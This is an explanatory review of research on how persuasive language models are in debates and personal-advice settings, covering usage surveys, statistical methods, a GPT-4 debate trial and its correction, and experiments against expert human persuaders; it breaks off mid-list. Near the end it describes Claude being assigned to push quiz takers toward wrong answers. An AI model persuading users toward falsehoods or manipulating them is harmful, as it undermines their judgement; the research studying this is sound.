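# Language models as debaters and as advisers on personal decisions

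## What do studies measure when they call a language model persuasive?

A large language model is a computer system that produces text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, then train it further to hold a conversation and follow instructions. A chatbot is a model that people talk to, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Since 2024 researchers have run experiments in which a chatbot argues with a person about a public question, and the chatbot has often moved opinions at least as far as a human opponent does. In this debate setting, the experimenter tells the model which side to take and measures the participant's opinion before and after.

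Outside the laboratory, people also ask chatbots about their own decisions, such as whether to see a doctor about a sore knee or take a job in another city. These conversations are advice settings. How much we can learn about them from the debate experiments depends on what those experiments measured.

### How many people ask chatbots for advice

Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of American adults used chatbots in June 2026. In August 2024, only 33% had ever tried one. In the UK, the government's technology department, DSIT, found that 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months, but that figure includes image generators as well as chatbots.

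Health is the best documented subject. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF, a health research organisation, found similar numbers with different questions. Its *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) puts the share at 32% over the past year, and Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* gives 29% for people who do so at least monthly. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports a lower figure, 20%, from a February question about getting "medical advice". Wording probably explains part of the gap, since someone who pastes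 in a lab result may not think of it as asking for advice.

"Training decisions" here means decisions about how to exercise and about which course or qualification to pursue. There is less data on exercise than on courses. The same February survey found that 20% of US adults use chatbots for diet and fitness information, but Pew did not separate diet from fitness. For courses, *The Role of AI in Student Decision Making* (2026), from the UK's university admissions service, UCAS, found that 48% of the AI users among UCAS's registered students had explored higher education options with AI. Only 10% trusted it for important decisions. In the United States, EAB's *Nearly Half of High School Students Now Use AI in College Search* (2026) found that 46% of high school students used AI in their college search, up from 26% in spring 2025.

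BDO's *Young people turn to AI & social media for career advice* (2026) reports that 29% of 2,000 people aged 18 to 25 use AI tools to inform their career decisions. CDI's *A fifth of graduates use AI tools for ‘careers advice’* reports a figure of nearly a fifth among students and graduates surveyed in 2025. BDO is an accountancy firm and EAB an education company, which is reason for a little caution about their numbers. All four surveys also concentrate on people near the start of their working lives, which leaves out people such as a 45-year-old considering retraining.

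Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, about 639,000. In roughly 6% of these, according to an automatic classifier, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of those conversations, 27% were about health and wellness and 26% about careers. A share this small can still represent many people when a service is as widely used as ChatGPT. Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026) relays OpenAI's estimate that just over 5% of ChatGPT messages concern health care.

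Surveys of heavy users give higher figures. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 31% of weekly users turn to a model at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, including help with important decisions. Their 2,002 participants came from an online research panel, and 93% of them had used a model before. An Ipsos study for the BBC found that 58% of the UK public had done so, so the panel probably overstates how common it is to turn to a model for support.

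### Persuasion, manipulation and personalization

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. It includes both a physiotherapist explaining a scan and a salesman inventing a deadline. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases by how the influence works. In rational persuasion, the persuader offers relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about the goal, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or impairs the listener's reasoning, for instance through false urgency or misrepresentation. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a form of manipulation. Coercion is separate because it works by taking options away.

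Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. If a chatbot uses invented statistics to frighten a smoker into quitting, there may be no outcome harm, because the smoker's lungs benefit. There is still process harm, because the chatbot bypassed the smoker's judgement. An honest, well-argued case for a nursing course can cause outcome harm without process harm if it leads someone into a job they hate.

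An opinion scale measures how much people's views change, but not why. Good evidence and a false deadline can both produce a ten-point shift, so a study that reports only that a model was persuasive doesn't show whether the model was honest. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of change "persuasive efficacy" and assess manipulation separately, by counting manipulative cues in what the model writes.

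Personalization means giving the model information about the person so it can tailor its words to them. The information may be a few facts, such as age and sex, or a full set of questionnaire answers. Findings differ on how much personalization helps, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest this is partly because studies define it differently. When a study's title says "personalized", it is therefore worth checking what information the model was given.

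### From a conversation to its consequences

When a fifty-year-old woman talks to a chatbot about lifting weights, several things have to happen in sequence before the conversation can affect her health, and researchers need a different measurement for each.

| Step | How researchers can measure it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| She hears an argument | Transcript of the conversation | Whether she believed it |
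| She changes her opinion | Agreement scale before and after | Whether she plans to do anything |
| She forms an intention | A question about her plans | Whether she carries them out |
| She acts | A later questionnaire, or gym records | Whether it did her good |
| She is better or worse off | Strength, pain or well-being over time, against a control group | Whether the change lasts beyond the study |

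Most debate studies measure only changes of opinion, which don't establish that people act on their new opinions or benefit from doing so. A woman may agree with a chatbot that lifting weights is good for people her age but have no money for a gym. She may sign up in January and stop in February. If she does keep going, she may hurt her back, or she may have been about to start anyway, in which case the chatbot changed nothing. People can also follow a chatbot's advice without changing their opinions. Someone who asks which of two stretches to do first has no prior opinion to shift, and may do what the chatbot suggests.

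Akbulut and colleagues criticize earlier experiments on models' influence for measuring only beliefs. In their own work, participants give a final opinion and are then asked to make a commitment in principle and, in a separate task, to commit money. These tasks measure something closer to action, though making a small payment in an experiment is still very different from changing one's diet.

Usage data come from real decisions, but Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead. Satisfaction ratings do not show this either. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 95% of people who use chatbots for health call the information at least somewhat helpful, but that rating does not measure their health.

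### How the experiments work

The basic method is to have a computer randomly assign participants either to talk to the model or to join a control group, which does not get the treatment. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, so a later difference between them is good evidence that the treatment caused it. If participants chose their own group instead, those who chose to talk to the model might already have been wavering.

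The measured effect depends on what the control group does. Akbulut and colleagues had control participants turn over information cards chosen to favour one option, and told the model to favour one option too. Their comparison therefore isolates what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. If the control group had read nothing, the comparison would also have captured the influence of the one-sided information, and the effect would probably have looked larger.

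Researchers measure attitude change by asking people how much they agree with a statement before and after the conversation, usually on a scale of 0 to 100 or 1 to 5. If the average rises from 40 to 52 in the group that talked to the model, and from 40 to 44 in the control group, the estimated effect is 8 points. That average could mean that the model moved everyone slightly, or that it moved one person in ten by 80 points and the rest not at all. The difference matters for a decision such as whether to have surgery, because a slight shift will rarely change a person's choice unless they were already nearly undecided.

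Careful teams also preregister their studies. Before collecting data, they publish a plan that fixes the hypothesis, the number of participants and the analysis. Without such a plan, a researcher who measured ten opinions could report only the two that changed.

Measuring action is harder, and researchers mostly rely on self-report. For example, in the UK trial of personal advice reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), participants were asked two to three weeks later whether they had followed the advice. People misremember, and some say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Observing behaviour, through a pharmacy record or a step counter for instance, avoids both problems but is more expensive and intrusive. Self-report is weaker still without a control group. In EAB's survey, 18% of students said they had dropped a college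 because of information in AI-generated search results, but there is no way to tell how many of them would have dropped it after reading the college's own website.

### Odds, odds ratios and confidence intervals

Many of these studies report results as odds, which are the number of people who had an outcome divided by the number who did not. Suppose 100 people debate a human and another 100 debate a model. Afterward, 32 people in the first group and 46 in the second agree with their opponent more than they did before.

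- Odds with the human: 32 ÷ 68 = 0.47
- Odds with the model: 46 ÷ 54 = 0.85
- Odds ratio: 0.85 ÷ 0.47 = 1.81

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the model and a human. A ratio of 1.81 means that the odds of someone changing their mind are 81% higher with the model. It doesn't mean that 81% of people changed their minds. In this example, 46% of people moved toward the model's side and 32% would have moved for a human, a difference of 14 people in every 100.

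The same odds ratio can also describe different gaps, so readers can't work out how many more people moved without knowing the starting percentage. If only 5% of people moved after debating a human, 81% higher odds would bring the figure to about 9%. If 80% moved, it would go to about 88%.

The 81% figure comes from a trial of debates against GPT-4, an OpenAI model, which became known for it when the results first appeared. The trial measured agreement on a five-point scale and compared the odds of ending up above a given point on that scale. A person who moves from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" therefore counts toward the effect while still disagreeing.

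Enock and Margetts report that, among weekly users, people with a degree had 86% higher odds of using models for practical tasks. About 91% of all weekly users do so at least occasionally. If the share were 88% among people without a degree, it would be about 93% among graduates, a gap of five points. Elsewhere in their report, regular users are "between 3.27 and 4.54 times more likely" to trust a model's information. Those numbers come from logistic regressions, which yield odds ratios, so the wording makes the difference sound bigger than it is. Raising a group's odds by a factor of 3.27 would take it from 50% to 77%, which is about one and a half times as likely.

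A confidence interval shows how far chance could have shifted the estimate. Researchers calculate a 95% interval by a method that, over many repetitions of the same experiment, would capture the true value 95% of the time. For the invented debate experiment, the interval runs from 1.02 to 3.22, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no advantage for the model to more than a tripling of the odds. With 50 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from 0.80 to 4.09. That range includes 1, so the experiment could not rule out that the two opponents were equally persuasive. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval would run from 1.51 to 2.17. Adding participants reduces only the error that comes from chance, so a large sample of keen chatbot users would still be unrepresentative.

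## What did the GPT-4 debate trial find?

The trial behind the 81% figure appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2025 as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4 in writing, and measured whether people ended up closer to their opponent's side. GPT-4 did best when it had a few facts about its opponent. Salvi and colleagues concluded that the facts had made it more persuasive, but in September 2026 they corrected an error in the calculation behind that conclusion.

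### How the debates worked

The participants were adults in the United States recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They debated between December 2023 and April 2024, and each earned $3.15 for about 16 minutes. Before debating, they filled in a survey about their gender, age, ethnicity, education level, employment status and political affiliation.

Every five minutes, the software matched everyone who had finished the survey with an opponent, and drew a topic and a side at random. The 30 topics were questions about American politics and society, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each debate went through four timed stages:

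1. Screening (1 minute): participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1, "strongly disagree", to 5, "strongly agree". They did not yet know which side they would argue.
2. Opening (4 minutes): both sides set out their main arguments.
3. Rebuttal (3 minutes): they answered each other's arguments.
4. Conclusion (3 minutes): they replied to the rebuttal or repeated their case.

Participants then rated their agreement again and guessed whether their opponent had been a person or an AI. The researchers told them which it was only after they had done both.

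The trial varied three things: whether the opponent was a person or GPT-4, whether the opponent was given the six facts, and whether people tend to have weak, medium or strong opinions on the topic. This made 12 conditions (2 × 2 × 3) with 50 debates each. Half of the 600 debates were between two people and half were between a person and GPT-4, so 900 people took part. The main analysis excludes the 150 people who were given facts about a human opponent, because the researchers wanted to know how those people affected the other side. Of the remaining 750, 150 debated GPT-4 when it was given the facts and 150 when it was not.

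The software was simple by current standards. According to an earlier working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), the researchers used gpt-4-0613 and told it to write only one or two sentences per stage. When they gave it the six facts, they also told it to use them "astutely" to convince its particular opponent, but never to mention them. A note in the prompt marked political orientation as important.

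The two sides argued opposite positions, so the researchers converted the ratings so that a higher score meant more agreement with the opponent. Suppose a woman has to argue for school uniforms and rates the idea 4 beforehand. Her score is 6 − 4 = 2. If she rates it 3 afterwards, her score rises to 3, which means she has moved one point towards her opponent's position.

### The result for each opponent

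Salvi and colleagues compared every arm with debates between two people who had no information about each other. The percentages below are changes in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent, adjusted for the participant's starting opinion.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the six facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
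| Human with the six facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05.

Only GPT-4 with the facts clearly did better than an ordinary human opponent. Its odds of persuading someone could be anywhere from a quarter higher to more than two and a half times as high. GPT-4 without the facts could have been anything from slightly less persuasive than a person to much more persuasive. People who had the facts did a little worse than people who didn't, but chance could easily explain that.

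GPT-4 also argued differently from the humans. Its text was more analytical and harder to read, while people told more stories and appealed more to what they had in common with their opponent. About three in four participants who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI. Those who debated a person correctly identified their opponent as human 52% of the time, no better than chance.

Participants who believed they were facing an AI had 37.4% higher odds of moving further toward their opponent's position. Perhaps they found it easier to concede when they weren't losing to a person. Or they may have found the arguments good and concluded that an AI must have written them. When Salvi and colleagues adjusted for these beliefs, the advantage of GPT-4 with the facts fell only to +70.2%. This makes it less likely that the advantage came from people conceding more readily to an AI, although the adjustment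 is not a clean test because participants guessed after the debate.

### Where the 64.4% comes from

Salvi and colleagues also express the main result in what they consider a more intuitive form. GPT-4 with the facts was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, "given that they were not equally persuasive". The number is the same odds ratio written as a probability:

1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 0.644

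The invented experiment from the previous section shows what the condition leaves out. In that example, 46% of people moved toward the model and 32% moved toward a human, which gave an odds ratio of 1.81. Now pick one person at random from each group and see who moved:

- Only the person who debated the model: 0.46 × 0.68 = 31.3% of pairs
- Only the person who debated the human: 0.32 × 0.54 = 17.3%
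- Both or neither: 51.4%

GPT-4 won 31.3% of all pairs and tied in 51.4%. If we exclude the ties, it won 64.4% of the remaining pairs. An experiment with few ties or with very many could produce the same 64.4%, so we can't tell from that figure alone how often GPT-4 did better.

This conversion is exact when there are only two outcomes, such as moving or not moving, but opinions vary by finer degrees. *Ordinal Probability Effect Measures for Group Comparisons in Multinomial Cumulative Link Models* (Agresti and Kateri, 2017) gives an approximation for the continuous opinion that presumably lies behind a five-point answer. The approximation raises the odds ratio to the power of 1/√2 before converting it, which turns 1.812 into about 60%. An even match would be 50%, so the advantage by this measure is about 10 percentage points instead of 14.

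Reports of the result often omit the condition about ties. The publisher's press release, on Scimex's page *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, describes GPT-4 as more persuasive "64% of the time" and doesn't mention ties. Scimex's own summary says "64% more persuasive", which is wrong. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, an October 2026 paper on medical chatbots, also omits the condition, although it warns against applying the effect size to health.

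### How far opinions moved

Odds don't show how far opinions moved, so Salvi and colleagues repeated the analysis with an ordinary linear regression. People whose GPT-4 opponent had the facts ended up 0.36 points closer to their opponent's position than people in ordinary human debates (interval 0.12 to 0.60). That is about a third of the step from "neutral" to "agree". The researchers trust this estimate less than the odds because it assumes all the steps on the scale are the same size.

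The raw averages in the working paper suggest that GPT-4 pulled people less than 0.36 points toward its side. In debates between two people, the average participant moved 0.22 points away from the opponent's side. When the opponent was GPT-4 with the facts, the average participant moved 0.14 points toward its side. The 0.36 points are the difference between these two results, and more than half of that difference comes from the human debates.

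The average change of 0.14 is also uncertain. Individual changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.18 in the working paper. With 150 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.05 to +0.33, so the average participant may not have moved toward GPT-4 at all.

Average opinions moved away from the opponent in every arm except the one where GPT-4 had facts about the participant. Salvi and colleagues call this a backfire reaction and relate it to earlier research in which people's views hardened after they had expressed them or met disagreement. In this trial, though, people moved toward the side they had been told to argue, which was not always the side they had started on. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people partly persuaded themselves by writing out their own case before reading their opponent's. The trial can't test this idea, since it had no group that wrote arguments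 without getting a reply. It also had no group that skipped the debate, so it can only compare GPT-4 with a human opponent.

The effect was less clear on topics where people tend to have strong opinions. GPT-4 with the facts raised the odds by 64.2% on these topics, but the interval runs from −14.7% to +216.1% (P = 0.14). The effect remained strong on the other topics. This is weak evidence that strong opinions are harder to shift, because 64.2% is not far below the overall 81.2% and each group of topics contains only a third of the data.

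The grouping of topics by opinion strength is also doubtful. Before the trial, up to 20 online workers rated each topic, and the researchers sorted the topics by how far the ratings were from neutral on average. This put abortion and the death penalty among the topics with weak opinions and school uniforms among those with strong ones. In the working paper, Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that the groups match the strength of the participants' own opinions very poorly. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether GPT-4 can persuade someone who already feels strongly.

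### The correction of September 2026

We can tell whether the six facts helped GPT-4 by comparing its performance with and without them. In the 2025 article, Salvi and colleagues reported a significant difference (P = 0.04) and wrote that GPT-4 with the facts "strongly outperforms" both GPT-4 without them and people who had them. The 2024 working paper gave the same P value.

*Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), which the journal published on 3 September 2026, explains that the P value came from a calculation error. When the researchers reran the analysis with the correct comparison group, they got P = 0.0678. The odds were 48.7% higher with the facts than without them, but the difference is not statistically significant because the interval, −2.9% to +127.6%, includes zero.

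The researchers now write that they "cannot conclusively establish" from this comparison that personalization gives GPT-4 an additional advantage. They caution against attributing the whole result to the personal facts, since GPT-4's general persuasiveness may explain part of it. They also corrected a misprint in several formulas, which used the symbol for the rating after the debate instead of the one for the rating before it. The figures in the table above did not change.

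Anyone can check the new estimate against that table. Both GPT-4 arms have the same human comparison group, which cancels out when we divide one odds ratio by the other:

1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.486

That is about 49% higher odds, which matches the correction apart from rounding. The division can't give the interval, which depends on how much opinions varied within each arm, so the researchers had to rerun the analysis to get it.

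Without a direct comparison between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them, the table doesn't show that the facts helped, even though only GPT-4 with the facts beat humans by a statistically significant margin. Gelman and Stern (2006) describe the mistake of concluding otherwise in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*. Gelman later gave an example on his blog, in *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), in which the same experiment is run twice and gives P = 0.005 the first time and P = 0.2 the second. Most researchers would call the first result very strong evidence and ignore the second.

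Gelman's example uses standard errors, which measure how much an estimate typically varies by chance. The first result is 2.81 standard errors from zero and the second is 1.28, a difference of 1.53. But both results are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large as that of either result. The difference is therefore only 1.53 ÷ 1.41 = 1.1 of its own standard errors, and chance alone often produces differences of that size. In the debate trial, the direct comparison comes to about 1.8 standard errors, which is more than in Gelman's example but less than the 1.96 needed for significance.

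A non-significant result doesn't show that the personal facts were useless. The data are compatible with anything from a very small disadvantage to more than twice the odds. Salvi and colleagues think the trial was probably too small to detect the difference. This is plausible, because they didn't calculate in advance how many participants they would need. Much larger tests of personalization now exist, such as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which training and prompting mattered more than personalization.

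Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in style between what GPT-4 wrote with the facts and without them, and they suggested that the facts had changed which issues it raised. That may be right, but given the correction, there may be no difference in persuasiveness to explain.

In the corrected text, the researchers still claim that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did, but the reported results don't establish this. Showing it would require comparing the effect of the information for GPT-4 (+48.7%) with its effect for people (−15.7%). Neither effect is significant, and the correction notice includes no test of the difference between them. The notice also lists no change to a sentence in the Discussion where the researchers describe GPT-4 debates with personal information as "significantly more effective" than those without it.

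The journal has updated the article on its site, but copies stored elsewhere may still have the original text. A copy is out of date if its "Aggregate results" section gives P = 0.04 for the comparison between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them.

### How much the limitations matter

Salvi and colleagues discuss four limitations. The first is that the study assigned sides at random, so some people defended a position they disagreed with. If people argue less well for things they don't believe, this gave GPT-4 an unfair advantage.

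In reply, the researchers adjusted for the human opponents' prior beliefs and found that these had no significant effect (P = 0.22). They also repeated the analysis using only opponents who agreed with the side they were given, and GPT-4 with the facts still did better, by 122.8%. The second analysis is stronger evidence, since a non-significant result can't show that belief makes no difference. It suggests that GPT-4's advantage wasn't due only to half-hearted opponents. But the interval for that estimate runs from +6.2% to +367.3%, so it's unclear how large the advantage would be against people who believed what they were arguing.

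Assigning sides at random also affects what counts as persuasion, which the replies don't address. Suppose a man who supports the death penalty has to argue against it, while GPT-4 argues for it. If he wavers a little while writing his case and then returns to his old view, GPT-4 hasn't changed his mind. Randomization makes such cases about equally common in every arm, so the comparison between GPT-4 and humans is still fair. But debating someone who was assigned a side is a different task from talking them out of an opinion they already held. Salvi and colleagues recommend that future studies pair people who really disagree.

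The time limits are a second problem, especially for people who had the six facts. They had four minutes in the opening to read about a stranger, work out how to use the facts and write an argument. The poor result in that arm may show only that people can't personalize an argument quickly, and a friend who has known someone for years doesn't have to do it in four minutes. GPT-4 was limited to one or two sentences per stage, which may also have made it less persuasive. The researchers have no data that would separate these effects.

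The third limitation is the debate format. Real arguments don't usually have an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and the participants are often not anonymous. Salvi and colleagues accept this and describe the trial as a proof of concept, not a realistic measure of how persuasive models are in everyday life.

Finally, the participants were paid volunteers from one website, Prolific, and only 4.8% of them were 65 or older. The researchers answer that earlier studies found Prolific's data to be better than its competitors' and often generalizable. That suggests people took the task seriously, but it doesn't make them representative. David Losada, a computer scientist who commented on the trial for Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025), called the sample biased and wanted to see the experiment repeated in other languages and countries.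 The human opponents also came from Prolific, so GPT-4 was competing with ordinary people. Other studies, such as *This House Debates AI* by Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, tested AI against experienced debaters.

The trial also measured opinions only once after the debate, within minutes of its end, so we don't know whether anyone still held their new opinion the next day.

The +81.2% is a poor guide to how a current model would do in the same debates, because GPT-4 is now an old model. In the same collection of comments, Josep Curto, who teaches data science, said that the study should be extended to models from other companies. He also wanted a test in which the model gathers information about the user during the conversation, since that is how people normally use a chatbot. Even versions of a single model can differ. In an account of three persuasion experiments, the UK AI Security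 Institute describes a marked difference in persuasiveness between two versions of the same model released seven months apart, which were the same size and differed only in the later stages of their training.

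## Can models out-persuade skilled people?

The people who debated GPT-4 were ordinary internet users who earned the same small fee whether or not they persuaded anyone. Someone who persuades for a living, or who could win £1,000 for doing it well, might be much harder to beat. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, tested newer models against such people, including world champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The models were more persuasive than every group. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and its revised title, from November, limits the claim to "text-based dialogue".

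### The human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered four experiments, in which 6,923 participants held 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a persuader, and rated it again. One proposal was to raise the state pension age, even if more people in demanding jobs then had to work into their late 60s. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The effects below are changes in rating, in points, minus any change in the control group.

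The researchers used six models from four companies, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They told the models to persuade by giving information, the strategy that had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

The least prepared human persuaders were 132 Prolific workers. They earned £12 an hour, plus £10 if they finished in the top tenth.

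The researchers also held a tournament to find out whether some amateurs are unusually persuasive. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 Prolific workers tried to persuade 2,634 other people, and the most effective persuaders advanced. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the models, and 87 took part. They earned £24 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For each conversation they also received £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the model, so someone two-thirds as effective as the model would get £10.

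The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which proposals to argue about, had three weeks' notice, and each did about eight hours of paid research. Their prizes and bonuses were the same as the tournament winners'.

Nineteen professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm took part in the third experiment. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on the job. The researchers paid them £140 an hour and told them the topics a week ahead.

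The June version of the paper gives these results:

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | Models' lead (points) | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
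| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

Skill clearly helped, since the debaters moved opinions nearly twice as far as ordinary Prolific workers did. But the models moved opinions by about 13 points, and before coaching the debaters achieved only about two-thirds of that effect.

Because a group average could hide an exceptional persuader, the researchers also estimated each person's effect separately. The best individual, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the models in the first two experiments. Each person had only a few conversations, so the researchers reduced noise by adjusting the estimates towards the average of each person's group. This could also have hidden an exceptional persuader. Without the adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the models', fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance if everyone had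 been exactly as persuasive as the models.

The models' lead was largest among people who disagreed with the proposal. It was 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of initial agreement and 3.7 points for someone three-quarters of the way up. This may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

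### Coaching the debaters

For the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool so they could study the model, much as chess and Go players have improved by studying programs that beat them. The debaters could talk to the model and read its instructions. They could also reread their own earlier conversations and see how far each one had shifted the other person's opinion. At any point in a conversation, they could see what the model would have written in their place.

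The debaters spent about eight hours with the tool and then returned to the same proposals. Their messages were 19% longer, and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to +2.5, so they may not have improved. The models' lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. The 6.0-point lead is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it compares the debaters only with the models in the first experiment, which did slightly better than the average across all three experiments.

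Every returning debater got the coaching, so some of the small improvement may have come from the practice of debating again. Eight hours of coaching is also very little compared with the nine years these debaters had spent, on average, learning to debate.

### Limiting the model to human speed

In the first experiment, the debaters wrote 54 words per message in about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words and began replying in less than a second. To see how much these differences mattered, the researchers assigned some participants in the second experiment to a model that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 51 words.

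The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, so that its average over the whole experiment would match the debaters':

target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations that have taken place. Suppose E is 51 words, and the model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations. Its new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. If it averages 45 words from then on, its final average will be 51.

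With these limits, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6. In the same experiment, models without the limits beat the limited ones by 4.2 points. Because the assignment was random, this is strong evidence that speed and length produced the lead over the best humans. We can't tell which of the two mattered more, because the experiment limited both at once.

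Hackenburg and colleagues think the underlying cause is information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. An automated fact-checker counted about 37 claims per conversation from the unlimited models and about 12 from the limited ones. Across the groups of humans and models, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants also rated the limited models' arguments about 12 points weaker and said they had learned about 12 points less. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only about half as much.

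This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for speed and length. The 89% describes a small number of group averages, and nobody randomly varied the number of claims. A longer message has room for more facts, but also for more examples and a fuller reply to the other person's last message. The coached debaters also don't fit the explanation well. Their 54% increase, or 1.6 extra claims, implies that they made between four and five claims per conversation. The limited models made about 12 and were no more persuasive.

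Even when a persuader makes many checkable claims, those claims may be false. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

The chat software may also have put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. It blocked copying and pasting to prevent the use of chatbot text, and stopped persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaigner who could paste from a file of prepared answers would be faster.

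### The donation experiment

The first three experiments measured only opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier research in which a model's effects on attitudes were unrelated to its effects on behaviour, and in which conversations full of information did less than others to get people to take political action. The models' lead in the first three experiments seemed to come from information, so there was reason to doubt that it would extend to behaviour.

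In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted in writing with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, while a control group chatted with a model about something else. A team at the canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

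In the revised version of the paper, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. In the June version, the increases were 17.2 and 6.4 pence, so Claude's was nearly three times as large.

The ratio is less certain than either version suggests. In the June version, the interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8 pence. If their true effect was 2 pence, Claude's 17.2 pence would be more than eight times as large, but if it was 12 pence, Claude's would be less than one and a half times as large. The difference in pence is more reliable, at 10.8 in the June version with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1. More people gave after talking to Claude, and those who did gave larger amounts.

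The donations are better evidence of influence than a rating, because participants gave away money they could have kept. But they had only just received the money and could lose at most £1. Hackenburg and colleagues call the decision "low-stakes" and say that results might differ for larger or recurring donations.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the first two experiments and about five months after the others. The models' average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of the original. The humans' effects had also faded substantially. When participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they donated. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36%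 and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. If opinions faded at a similar pace here, most of the loss came in the first month.

### Persuading people of wrong answers

Quiz questions have right answers, so researchers can check whether participants ended up with better ones, which they can't do for opinions on policy. Liu, Salvi and colleagues' *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports a quiz experiment with 1,242 people from Prolific. Other papers often cite it as Schoenegger et al., after the first author of an earlier version.

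Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software assigned the persuader either the right answer or the wrong one to promote. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer.

Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human. These percentages include people who would have chosen that answer anyway, so it's more useful to compare the number of correct answers with the 70.2% that people got right on their own:

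- When the persuader promoted the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a human.
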